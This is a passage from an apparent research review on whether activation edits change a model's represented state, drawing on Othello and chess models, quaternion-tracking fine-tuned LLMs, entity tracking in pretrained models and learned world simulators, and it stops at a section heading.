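In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026), Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar repeated the piece-removal test on another chess model, with nearly 500,000 edits and better controls. The edited model put 88.8% of its probability on moves that would be legal without the piece, compared with 41% for the unedited model. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the size of the change doesn't explain the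 result.

Davis and colleagues also tried adding the model's own activation from six tokens later in the game. The model then put only 62% of its probability on moves legal on the later board and 55% on moves legal on the current one. Although the added activation came from a real position, mixing it with the current activation seems to have left the model without a clear representation of either board.

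One of their examples is closer to the belief test than removing a piece. After the moves e4 and d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to White's e4 pawn capturing the black pawn on d5. They then moved Black's pawns in the model's internal board so that one blocked the e4 pawn and none was where it could capture. After this edit, the model gave almost no probability to any move by the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn.

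### When the same edit fails

The success of editing in Othello depends on the rules of the game. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three simpler versions. Two let a player place a disc next to any disc of their own color, one with flipping and one without. The third keeps the normal placement rule but drops flipping. They edited each model with a linear probe and with an "inverse map", a small network trained to turn a board description into an activation.

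| Version of the game | Probe's skill at reading the board (1 is perfect) | Edit through the probe | Edit with the inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flipping | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The probe reads the board very well in all four versions of the game, but editing through it works only in the standard one. When discs never flip, each keeps the color of the player who placed it, so the list of moves already gives the color. Brodjian and colleagues think that complicated rules leave a model few ways to predict well without tracking something like the board, while simpler rules allow shortcuts. In the last version, every game fills the same checkerboard, so a square's color never varies. The training data contain no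 examples of what follows from the other color, so the model may have no belief about the square's color to change.

A failed edit can also mean that the researcher made the wrong change to the activations. In the game with adjacent placement and no flipping, the inverse map scored +0.86 when Brodjian and colleagues trained it for one particular move number, but it still failed at steps where the other player was to move. The model could evidently use a different disc color, but the general-purpose edits did not reliably supply it.

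### Could local rules pass the test?

Legal predictions on an edited board might come from many small rules instead of a general understanding of the game. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules by fitting each MLP neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In one layer, the trees predicted activity well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that one square is empty, the next on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own.

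Singh and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by silencing those for one pattern that makes a square legal. Away from the center of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same square legal. The effect is specific to the pattern but far from complete, so other parts of the network must also support the prediction.

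A model using rules like these could pass the editing test even on unreachable boards. Each rule depends on only a few squares, and those squares can be arranged as they would be in a real game even when no game could produce the whole board. Low error on unreachable boards therefore rules out the possibility that the model relies on stored games, but not that it uses a large collection of local patterns.

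This is a weak objection to saying that the edit changed a represented state. Othello defines a legal move by a list of line patterns, any one of which is enough. If many neurons read the disc on C4 from the same record and all respond correctly to its new color, the record is functioning as a representation of the board. Rules that bypass the record and work directly from the list of moves would count against saying that the edit changed a represented state.

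There are signs that the model has a second way to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board does. But when they edited discs in this part of the game, errors still fell from 1.988 to 0.112, so the final prediction mostly followed the edited board regardless of what the early layers had computed.

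Local rules that build the board are more worrying than those that read it. Singh and colleagues describe an early neuron, found in previous work, that responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved, without checking the colors of the discs. This shortcut may usually work in ordinary games, but if an edit had changed the color of D4, playing A4 might no longer trap anything in that row. A researcher would have to play another move to see whether the neuron marked the squares wrongly.

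### What happens after the next move

Nanda and colleagues describe their edit as making the model believe in an altered board. The evidence supports this only for the next move, because the scores only measure whether the model's predictions match the moves that the edited board allows now. The researchers write the new state s̃ but do not then apply an operation a and check for T(s̃, a).

An experiment by Nanda and colleagues comes a little closer to testing an update. They found a direction that marks a disc as having just flipped, and subtracted it for one such disc. The model's predictions moved toward those for a board on which that disc had not flipped, and errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. But this edit changes the result of the last move, and the experiment still doesn't show how the model would handle the next one.

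Brodjian and colleagues show how a one-step score can mislead. They also trained a model on Rayworld, a simulation of two moving discs seen as a strip of pixels, and used an inverse map to move a disc. The next frame changed as it should, and the edit scored +0.59. Their analysis suggests that the map had written a rough version of the next frame into the activations rather than the disc's position. This explanation is less likely for Othello, because edits there stop working at the layers that compute the legal moves.

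A longer test would need a baseline from unedited models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello. With the full set of synthetic games, the models' error rate was below 0.1% when producing one move but between 2.8% and 6.2% when producing two in a row. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the probability that Othello-GPT assigns to illegal next moves, averaged over 1,000 games. It grew as the games went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

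The version trained on championship games would be a poor choice for such a test. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which that model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. If a model doesn't treat the same board as the same state, it is unclear what an edited board should make it do later.

A researcher could test the standard model with the row of four squares. With Black to move, the researcher would change the second white disc to black, have Black play somewhere that doesn't affect the row, and check whether the model now treats the empty square as a legal move for White. If no other line makes that move legal, it is legal only if the edit has lasted. The model would also have to switch the edited disc from "mine" to "yours", because White is now to move.

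None of these Othello and chess studies scores an edited model on the moves that follow. An edit may fail to carry over to those moves because, if a researcher edits one position after the fourth layer, the change doesn't reach the first four layers at the next position, and they start rebuilding the board from the moves actually played. Brodjian and colleagues report that an edit can last through a rollout if they also rewrite the history.

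## Editing a tracked state and changing the next operation

Shih and colleagues ran the test that the Othello and chess studies lack, applying a further operation after the edit. They used language models that they had first trained to write down a changing state step by step. (The same paper's experiments with function vectors, a kind of steering vector, come out differently.)

### A world with a hidden sign

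The world has eight states, and each move leads from one to another. In one version, called Q8, the states are the quaternions ±1, ±i, ±j and ±k. A move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. The rules are i² = j² = k² = −1, ij = k, jk = i and ki = j, and swapping the order of two different letters changes the sign, so ji = −k.

Each state has a visible part, its letter (counting 1 as a letter), and a hidden bit, its sign. The letter depends only on whether the number of moves of each type is odd or even, so the model can work it out without using their order. The sign also depends on the order. Starting from 1, i then j leads to ji = −k, while j then i leads to ij = k. The sign is "hidden" only in the sense that counting the moves of each type doesn't determine it.

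The other version, D8, uses the eight rotations and reflections of a square, and its hidden bit distinguishes positions that differ by a half turn. The two versions have the same visible part but update the hidden bit by different rules, so a result found in both is less likely to depend on the details of one rule.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 3,782 sequences of one to six moves, each in three phrasings. The prompt gives a starting state and the full list of moves. The model writes the state after every move, using one token for the visible part and one for the hidden bit, and finishes with the final state. For comparison, they tested the original model and a version fine-tuned on the same sequences to write only the final state.

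### One trial

Suppose the walk starts at 1 and the moves are i, j and i. The correct trace is i, then −k, then j. The researcher supplies the trace through −k, so the last token the model has read stands for the minus sign. Without an edit, the model should write j next, with a plus sign.

The edit takes place at the token for the minus sign, just before layer 12 of 28. From other examples, the researchers have computed μ(s), the average activation at this position when the current state is s. To change −k to k, they apply

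h ← h + Π(μ(k) − μ(−k))

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies in a 16-dimensional subspace. The written token doesn't change. If later layers work from the edited state, they should multiply k by i and get −j, with a minus sign. Had the next move been j, they should get i, with a plus sign.

| Next move | From the original state, −k | From the edited state, k | With a bias toward "plus" |
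|---|---|---|---|
| i | j (plus) | −j (minus) | plus |
| j | −i (minus) | i (plus) | plus |

Because the text still contains the minus sign, the model can't arrive at the edited world's answer by reading its own transcript.

### The measures and the explanations they rule out

Shih and colleagues call the part of the activation they edit a register, after the small stores that hold a processor's working values. Register agreement is the share of trials in which the model's next hidden bit is the one that follows from the edited state. It was 0.80 in Q8 and 0.91 in D8. Edits of the same rank in a random subspace, or in the part of the activation outside the register, gave about 0.02, so the effect depends on which part of the activation is edited. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the edited state worked no better than editing the register.

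Selectivity, called counterfactual update selectivity in the paper, is twice the register agreement minus one because the hidden bit has only two values. It is 0.595 in Q8 and 0.825 in D8. A positive score shows that the model uses the edited information. A probe reads the hidden bit perfectly at the edited token in every model, including the one with no training on the task, because the bit is the token written there.

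The move-swap control tests whether the edit pushes the model toward a fixed answer. It keeps the edited state the same, changes the upcoming move, and counts only cases where the two moves lead to different hidden bits. The score is how often the model gives the answer for the actual move minus how often it gives the answer for the other move. A fixed preference for "plus" would score about zero if the trials were balanced. The scores were 0.57 in Q8 and 0.68 in D8, so the model gave the answer for the actual move in roughly 79% and 84% of these trials.

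The edit might also have supplied the model with the next answer, because the prompt lists all the moves in advance and the activation at one step could already contain the result of the next. The conflicting-continuation control tests this by taking an activation from a real run in which the model was in the edited state but the following move led to the other hidden bit, and inserting it into the current run. The model can then either apply the current move or copy the old result. In Q8 it followed the current move in 80% of trials and the old result in 20%, a gap of 0.595. In D8 the gap was 0.805.

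The results replicated in a second model family. In Mistral-7B, after the same training, register agreement was 0.93 in Q8 and 0.94 in D8, and the gaps in the two controls were between 0.84 and 0.89.

The models that weren't trained on written traces scored around 0.5 on register agreement. Shih and colleagues conclude that training on traces creates a register the model can compute from. However, a model that did the task correctly and ignored the edit would score close to zero, as the trained model did with random edits. A score of 0.5 suggests that the comparison models were guessing the next sign, so their results can't show how an edit would affect a model that had learned to track the state in some other way.

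### Why the edited answer is always the opposite one

None of these controls rules out the possibility that the edit merely makes the model reverse its next answer. In both groups, flipping the hidden bit of the current state flips the hidden bit of the next state, whatever the move. For quaternions, this is the rule m(−s) = −(ms). The edited world's answer is therefore always the opposite of the original world's, so an edit that only reversed the answer would score perfectly. It would also pass the move-swap control, because the answer it reversed would already depend on the move. It would pass the conflicting-continuation control because the old result always matches the original world's answer, so reversing that answer gives the right result.

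The same problem arose with the two boxes, but neither of the remedies suggested there works here. The model has no third sign to give, and because every move can be undone, no move can turn two different states into the same state.

Editing the visible part would help. Suppose the edit changed −k to −i instead of to k. If the next move is i, the edit changes the next state from j to 1 but the sign stays plus, so a model that only reversed its answers would get this case wrong. If the next move is j, the edit changes the next state from −i to k, and the sign changes from minus to plus.

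Still, reversal is not a very natural explanation of the results. The correct next sign is the current sign, reversed for certain combinations of letter and move. A model that computes it this way will reverse its answer whenever an edit flips the current sign, because the reversed answer is correct for the edited sign.

Shih and colleagues also traced how the edited bit affects the next answer, and their results fit this account. In Q8, most of the effect passes through a single attention link in layer 22, from the edited token to the position where the model predicts the next hidden bit. Cutting the link reduced selectivity from 0.595 to 0.035, and restoring it brought the effect back. The route was more spread out in D8, where the same link accounted for 24% of the effect and a set of four links for 69%. Later layers evidently retrieve the edited sign and use it to compute the next one.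 But the edit never alters the harder part of the calculation, which is determining which combinations of letter and move reverse the sign.

Cutting the Q8 link left the model's unedited answers about 82% correct, so the model probably has another way to get the sign, perhaps from the list of moves.

The register is very small. Editing one dimension was enough for the full effect in Q8, and editing two was enough in D8. Editing only the first of the two in D8 failed because that direction, along which the activations varied most, wasn't the one the model used. A researcher who had tried only that direction might have concluded that there was no register to edit.

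### When the model writes its own trace

In the main experiment, the researchers supplied the trace up to the edited token. In a further test, the model generated the trace itself, and they kept only the runs that were correct up to that point, which were 77% of runs in D8 and 46% in Q8. Register agreement was 0.90 in D8 and 0.66 in Q8, so only D8 met the 0.70 threshold they had set in advance.

They then let the model continue to the end. In D8, about 86% of runs were on the edited branch at each of the next three states, and 85% gave the final answer that follows from the edit. In Q8, about 70 to 73% were on the edited branch at the later states, and 72% gave the final answer that follows from the edit. The move-swap gap was 0.64 in D8 and 0.26 in Q8. The conflicting-continuation gap in D8 fell to 0.385, less than half its value with a supplied trace, though the estimate is imprecise.

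These later steps are weaker evidence than the first, because the model may only be continuing from the sign it has just written. The D8 figures fit this explanation, since agreement is 90% at the first step and declines little afterwards. Rerunning the transcript without the edit, as Berg and Kaiser did, would show how much the stored activations contribute.

### Forked futures

The register experiment depends on knowing the state and the transition rule in advance. For most of what a language model represents, nobody can write these down. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) propose a method that doesn't require a researcher to name the state. They ask whether a model contains one compact representation that many later computations use, much as different programs can use the same data through a software interface, or API.

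The method, called forked futures, starts with a prompt that describes a situation, such as the contents of a program's registers, a network of relations or the premises of a proof. The researchers save the model's activation at the end of the prompt. Only then do they choose what comes next from a bank of operations, which includes querying a value, comparing two values, running an instruction and checking a claim. Each operation k produces a probability distribution over the model's responses, written σₖ(h) for a saved activation h. The set of these distributions is the activation's future causal signature. Two activations count as the same state if their signatures are close, on average, across the operations:

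distance(h, h′) = average over k of JS(σₖ(h), σₖ(h′))

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical.

If the operation is chosen after the activation is saved, the activation can't contain an answer prepared for that operation. Shih and colleagues needed the conflicting-continuation control because their prompts reveal every move at the start.

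The data include pairs of situations that give the same answer now but different answers later. For example, two programs might return the same register value when queried but different values after a further instruction. A method that looked only at the current answer would treat them as the same state. Other sets of prompts describe one situation in different words and should count as the same state. In the story of the boxes, "the key is in the blue box" and "the blue box holds the key" should have matching signatures. A state in which the model is only more likely to say "blue" should have a different signature, because the model would respond differently to a swap.

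Ma and colleagues then compare four ways a model might organize this information. A Shared architecture uses one code for all operations, a Local architecture uses a separate code for each, a Mixture combines shared and separate codes, and a Distributed architecture spreads the information over many components. They fit each architecture to the saved activations and score it by description length, which is roughly the information needed to specify the model's responses using that code, with a penalty for complexity. An architecture must also reproduce the signatures accurately enough to qualify.

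The Shared architecture gave the shortest description in both of the models studied in detail, neither of which had special training for the tasks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B it needed 1.292 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 1.508 for the next best architecture. For Llama-3-8B the figures were 1.187 and 1.481. All four architectures reproduced the signatures about equally well, so the case for Shared is its shorter description.

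A short description could still come from a code that the model doesn't use. To check this, Ma and colleagues transplanted the code from one situation into the model's processing of another. With the Shared code, 91% of transplants produced the intended result and 88% of unrelated details stayed the same. With Local codes, the figures were 72% and 75%. Blocking the paths the method identified removed 75% of the effect, while blocking comparable paths removed 15%.

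The paper also averages three scores, which measure how well an intervention succeeds on the target, preserves other details, and avoids copying irrelevant content from the donor. This average is hard to interpret because an intervention that did nothing would still score about 0.67, so the separate scores are more useful.

To test whether the method favors Shared by construction, Ma and colleagues built 16 small transformers, four with each architecture, and ran the method without giving it the architecture labels. It classified 14 correctly. The two errors were both Local models, one labeled Shared and the other Mixture. The method therefore mislabeled one of the 12 models that weren't Shared as Shared, a rate of 8.3%, which is above the paper's 5% target. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 40%.

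The result also depends on which operations are in the bank. Two states that respond alike to every operation in the bank may respond differently to one outside it, so adding operations can split a state in two but can never show that the bank is complete. Ma and colleagues limit their claim to the structured tasks, layers and architectures they tested. They also note that small, purpose-built transformers may be easier to classify than models with large-scale pretraining, and that a real model may use several overlapping routes.

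Forked futures and the register experiment both fit the view that a belief is partly defined by its role, but they test different parts of that role. A signature shows which situations a model treats alike, but not whether its responses are right. A model that predicted that swapping two boxes leaves their contents in place would still have a valid signature. To check whether a model responds correctly to an edited state, a researcher needs a known transition rule, like the one for quaternions.

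### From trained trackers to ordinary models

Shih and colleagues trained their models to write the current state after every move, in a fixed vocabulary and at known positions. This training strongly favors models that keep the state in one place and read it from there. It isn't clear that ordinary models do the same.

Even a model trained to write its steps may not use all of them. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve multiplication and grid-path problems step by step, then changed single numbers in its written work. Later steps usually changed to match. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471 instead of 59451, which is the result of using the altered digit. But when the multiplication was by 1, the model tended to ignore the altered digit and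 copy the original number. An activation edit at such a step would presumably also fail to change later steps, since the model has a shortcut that doesn't need the stored value.

When models learn to reason from rewards for correct final answers, training does less to keep their state readable. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that this training doesn't particularly constrain the reasoning tokens as long as they help produce the final answer. A written value in such a model could serve as a register, but the training doesn't guarantee it.

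A model that doesn't write out its steps may also track the state differently. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied models trained to work out the order of objects after a sequence of swaps. The models learned methods resembling an associative scan, which combines neighboring operations into blocks, then those blocks into larger ones. In such a model, an activation partway through might represent the combined effect of several swaps instead of the current order. An edit meant to change the current order could easily fail to do so.

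The most direct evidence that ordinary models track state differently comes from a task much like the story of the boxes. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". They then asked what one of the boxes contained. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token before the answer predicted whether an object was in that box with almost 90% accuracy, where chance was about 50%. Probes for each mentioned object's location among all the boxes had accuracy below 30%, where chance was about 12%. Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results. The models seem to gather the information they need when the question arrives instead of updating the contents of every box as they read.

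This strategy causes mistakes that a running record would prevent. When the instructions remove an object, the models mark the object as removed without tying the mark to a box. If the hat is in Box 3 and the instruction is to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama nevertheless omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases, and Llama did so in 49%. Erasing the mark from the activation restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's.

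A model that works this way may have no activation between two instructions that holds the current contents of the boxes. If a researcher edited the best candidate for such an activation and saw no effect, that would not show that the model lacks beliefs about the boxes, because it may form them only when someone asks. The researcher could edit the removal mark, but that changes the model's record of an event, and the new contents follow from the altered history.

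Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count long sequences of identical items. No item records the total, so a model can't find the answer by retrieving one earlier token. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a donor sequence of a different length, left the original text unchanged, and then added more items. If the transplanted activations carry the count, the model's answer should be the donor sequence's count plus the number of new items.

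Like the register experiment, this experiment edits a state and then has the model perform a further operation, but it uses ordinary open models with no special training for the task. The answer matched the prediction exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Writing a model's own activations back changed nothing. Pushing the answer toward the donor's count wouldn't produce these matches, because the predicted answers also include the new items. Many answers didn't match, but the exact matches are hard to explain unless the edited activations supplied a count that later computation added to.

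Dai and Fan applied the same method to gemma-4-26b on a task in which objects swap places. The transplant moved the model's answers toward the donor's locations in 28 to 59% of questions, depending on the version of the task, compared with 13 to 39% for a sham edit. The effect is smaller here and harder to separate from the control. The model still correctly reported the swap that differed between the two histories in every case, so the edit changed where the model placed the objects without changing its ability to read the history.

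The model gave those answers immediately after the question. When it could reason first, it went back to the list of swaps and undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases. The models in the register experiment also had the full list of moves in context, along with a written sign that contradicted the edit. But their training traces were all correct, so training never required them to check the current state against the moves that led to it.

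## Whether one edit carries through a long simulation

In the last experiments, language models could look back at the original text, which still described the unedited situation. A learned simulator can avoid this problem. It is a neural network, also called a world model, that predicts how a scene changes from one moment to the next. A recurrent simulator keeps everything it retains in a hidden state, a vector z that it updates at each step:

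zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ)

A decoder turns each state into a prediction, such as a picture or the positions of objects. When researchers stop supplying observations, the simulator continues from its own state.

A simulated world allows a stricter test than text does. Researchers who know its exact rules can change one feature, run the rules forward, and compute the whole future that the edited simulator should predict. Unlike the models in the register experiment, the simulator also doesn't write text that it later reads. In a recurrent simulator, only the hidden state can carry an edit forward, so the edit's effect has to persist there after the researchers stop applying it.

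### Changing a disc's velocity

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained recurrent simulators on two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off its walls and each other. Each disc has a horizontal and vertical position and velocity, so eight numbers describe this world, while the simulator's hidden state has 192. The simulator receives noisy positions and velocities for five frames, nothing for the next two, and then one more observation. The researchers then edit the hidden state once to change one velocity component of one disc, and the simulator runs for 12 steps without further observations or edits.

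They first checked that the simulator could handle the change when it observed the new velocity directly. This is like giving an unedited language model the story in which the key really is in the blue box. In the three models they later used for replication, at least 92% of runs passed in every such test. The check is necessary because a simulator can be useful without being accurate. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that, across three kinds of simulator, high reward on control tasks did not imply faithful internal dynamics.

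To build the edit, Liu and Chen ran the simulator twice on each of 1,024 examples, with the same history and the same noise. One run received the original final observation and the other received the changed one. The difference between the two hidden states shows what the new velocity changes inside the model. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract r directions from these differences. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the edit is

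z ← z + Uc

where c contains r numbers that say how far to move along each direction. The number of directions, r, is the rank of the edit.

For a new case, the researchers need to choose c without looking at the hidden state that the changed observation would have produced. They fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from the eight numbers describing the world and the requested velocity change to c. This makes the edit "addressable", meaning that a researcher can compute the edit for a requested change directly.

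Liu and Chen chose in advance which ranks to try: 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32. A run passed if five errors stayed within preset limits: the error in the edited velocity, the error in derived quantities such as the distance between the discs, the error in the next 12 states, the error in the seven numbers the edit should leave alone, and any violation of the world's physical rules. To pass, a model had to meet these limits in at least 80% of runs without collisions, and in at least 80% of runs where the original discs collide and the edit changes what follows. Rank 4 was the smallest at which at least two of three models passed.

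They then froze the procedure and trained three new models, again requiring two of the three to pass.

| New model | Runs passed, no collisions | Runs passed, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The third model failed only on runs without collisions, so the procedure met the rule. A replication on three models is still fairly small.

The limits are also generous. The edits change a velocity by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264, and the permitted error in that velocity is at least 0.139, so a run in which either of the smaller edits had no effect could still pass on this measure. This makes the controls important. Random changes of the same size as the edit failed in all three new models, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also gave the results the controls required.

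The most convincing controls come from a harder version of the task, in which the researchers changed both velocity components of a disc at once. The models had never trained on double changes, and the researchers reused the directions and the map they had fitted to single ones. In the median model, 90.1% of edited runs passed, compared with 97.0% when the model observed the change directly. Making no edit, editing the other disc, and asking for a velocity change of the same size in the wrong direction all failed to reproduce the effect. The failure of the wrong-direction edit is hard to explain unless the simulator is using the particular velocity written into its state. Reversing an answer might explain the quaternion results, but it couldn't produce the right path here.

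The same method failed for position. Liu and Chen moved a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20, and the edited runs passed the basic test in all three models, but so did runs with no edit or a random edit. This is probably because the shifts were too small to matter. Without a collision, a disc that starts 0.20 out of place stays 0.20 out of place, while the largest velocity edit moves a disc by about 0.79 over the 12 steps. The result shows only that the test couldn't detect whether the edit had changed the position in the hidden state, not that position is missing from it.

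The training also makes these edits more likely to work. Half of the training runs contained a sudden velocity change of the kind the edit imitates, so the simulator was trained to continue from a velocity that didn't fit the earlier motion. Liu and Chen didn't test the edit on models trained only on ordinary motion. The simulator also receives velocity as an input, so it doesn't have to infer it from a series of positions.

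### Why four directions are only an entry point

Rank 4 is the smallest rank Liu and Chen tried that works for this kind of edit, and they warn against treating it as the size of the simulator's state. Describing the discs' world takes eight numbers, so four wouldn't be enough. Rank 4 may work for the edit because an edit can change only four velocity components.

Most of the edit's effect leaves the original four directions almost immediately. Liu and Chen fitted a linear approximation to one step of the simulator and found that only about 2 to 3% of the response to a change in those directions stayed within them. The rest spread through the other dimensions.

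In a follow-up, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked where it goes. At each step they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in the current hidden state alters the next one. Multiplying the Jacobians from successive steps shows where the model's own dynamics carry the four starting directions:

Uₖ = Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀U

They then measured what share of the difference between the edited and unedited states, by squared length, lay in each set of directions. After one step, the original directions contained 0.8% to 13.7% of the difference, depending on the model, while the transported directions contained 86.9% to 97.4%. After 12 steps, the transported directions still contained at least 87.8%.

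A researcher who measured only the original directions would have concluded that the edit had nearly vanished after one step, although it was still steering the simulation. A probe trained at one moment and applied at another can lead to the same mistake. To tell whether an edit has faded, researchers need to examine the predictions or the whole difference between the edited and unedited states.

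### Repairing a simulation that has drifted

The discs allow a clean test, but their world is very simple. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits in three simulators that produce pictures. DIAMOND generates each frame from the previous four, DreamerV3 has a recurrent state, and STORM is a transformer. Each simulated three tasks: Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole; and CoinRun, a platform game.

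Each simulator receives some real frames and then generates four frames on its own, during which its predictions can drift from the real scene. The researchers then edit the next prediction and let the simulator continue for eight more steps. Their main edit, Reference Activation Patching, replaces an activation with the one the simulator would have computed from the real observation. Because this edit corrects the simulator toward what actually happened, it shows whether a correction lasts, but not whether the simulator would follow the rules from a situation that never occurred.

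Each edited run is paired with an unedited run that starts from the same event and uses the same actions and random noise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that if hidden background factors also change between two runs, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of one decision. The same holds for an edit. Without this pairing, a simulator that samples at random could produce two different futures even with no edit.

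In one CoinRun example, the edit raised STORM's accuracy in drawing the terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps after editing stopped, accuracy was 70.0% in the edited run and 61.3% in the untouched one. Both runs lost accuracy over those steps, so the edit's effect is the gap between them, which shrank from about 24 points to about 9. Yao and colleagues chose this example because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. Across all CoinRun levels, STORM's average gap was 6.2 points at the edit and 2.7 points eight steps later.

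The repair improved later predictions in all nine combinations of simulator and task. The table gives the average gain in points over the unedited run, first for one step after the edit and then for all eight steps.

| Simulator | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.8 → 10.8 | 6.0 → 9.0 | 7.1 → 4.1 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.1 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 0.9 | 1.1 → 1.2 |
| STORM | 5.2 → 3.6 | 8.5 → 8.9 | 4.6 → 3.4 |

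The average shrinks in five combinations and grows in the other four. By the eighth step, DIAMOND's gain on CoinRun is no longer clearly above zero.

The pattern depends more on the task than on the simulator, since the gain shrinks for every simulator on Crafter and grows for every one on Cartpole. A plausible reason is that the view in Crafter moves with the player and brings in terrain that the edit contained no information about. In Cartpole, the cart and pole stay in view, and a small error in the pole's angle can grow, so an early correction may help more later.

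These gains come from an edit that copies the right activation from the real scene. Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods that compute the edit without copying that activation, including a version of Liu and Chen's. That version gained 1.1 points over eight steps with DreamerV3 on Cartpole and less than 0.4 everywhere else. It had 15 to 36 training events per task, compared with 1,024 in the original study, so these results may reflect the amount of data more than the method.

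### What carries the repair forward

To find out which part of a simulator carries the edit, Yao and colleagues reset one part of its state to its unedited value one step after the edit. They then measured how much of the gain remained over steps 9 to 24.

In DIAMOND, the newest frame carries almost all of the edit's effect. On Crafter, the repair added 5.4 points in these later steps. Restoring the newest frame removed the gain, while restoring the three older frames left it unchanged. DIAMOND has no separate hidden state, so its frames play the same role as a language model's transcript. The lasting gain is therefore weak evidence that the edit changed anything beyond the frames.

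DreamerV3 gives better evidence. The edit changes a randomly sampled part of its state, and the next update passes the change into its recurrent memory. One learned edit on Cartpole produced a later gain of 4.95 points. Restoring the sampled part to its unedited value left 4.77 points of that gain, but restoring the memory left only 0.28. The effect of a random edit of the same size barely depended on the memory. In STORM, the repair on Cartpole depended about equally on the sampled part and the stored history.

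### What it means when the effect shrinks

A shrinking effect may mean the edit was too weak. In DIAMOND on Crafter, Yao and colleagues kept the direction of the repair but reduced it to the size of a learned edit, and the average gain over eight steps fell from 10.8 points to 0.5. Enlarging an edit helps only if its direction is right. When they enlarged one learned edit on the same task to the size of the full repair, a gain of 0.2 points became a loss of 3.4.

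An edit's effect may also fade because the simulator shrinks all differences between states over time. If each step multiplies any difference between two states by at most λ, with λ below 1, then at most λʰ of the original difference remains after h steps. With λ = 0.9, that is at most 43% after eight steps. A difference that came from a real observation would shrink too. Comparing the edited run with one in which the simulator observed the changed scene would show whether the loss is specific to the edit.

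Finally, unedited parts of the state may undo the change, much as the earlier positions in Othello-GPT restored the original color of a disc. DreamerV3's memory still reflects the drifted scene when the edit is made, and the next prediction depends on both the memory and the edited part. If editing both makes the effect last longer, the memory was probably undoing the edit. Yao and colleagues didn't run the comparisons needed to tell which explanation accounts for the five shrinking gains. A repair is also less likely to be undone than an edit toward a situation that never happened, because it agrees with the real frames the simulator has already processed.

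An edit can also last and have the wrong consequences. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, edited a simulator of a swinging pendulum and compared the change in its predictions, Δŷ, with the change in the true motion, Δy:

relative error = ‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / ‖Δy‖

The denominator also includes a small constant. A simulator that ignored the edit would score 1, and one whose response was correct but too weak would score between 0 and 1. Fading alone therefore can't push the score above 1. Depending on the training settings, the average score was between 0.84 and 1.05 after five steps, between 1.29 and 1.61 after ten, and between 1.73 and 2.27 after 25.

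The scores at 25 steps are weak evidence about the edit, because in five of the seven settings the unedited simulator's predictions were less accurate than assuming that the pendulum didn't move. At ten steps its predictions were still fairly accurate, so general inaccuracy is less likely to explain the scores there. But Francisco and colleagues tested states outside the simulator's training range, and they read its predictions through a linear map that may have missed part of the response. They also used a statistical method to choose which directions to edit, and that method doesn't guarantee that the simulator uses those directions to represent the pendulum's motion.

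## Editing entities, intermediate facts and plans in ordinary text

Researchers can compute the whole future that an edited simulator of two bouncing discs should predict, but they can rarely do this for ordinary text. If an edit makes a model treat Dallas as a city in California, many sentences could reasonably come next, so a researcher can only check whether the model's answer is among the acceptable ones. The strength of the evidence then depends largely on how many different consequences of the edit the researcher checks.

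### Two empty beakers

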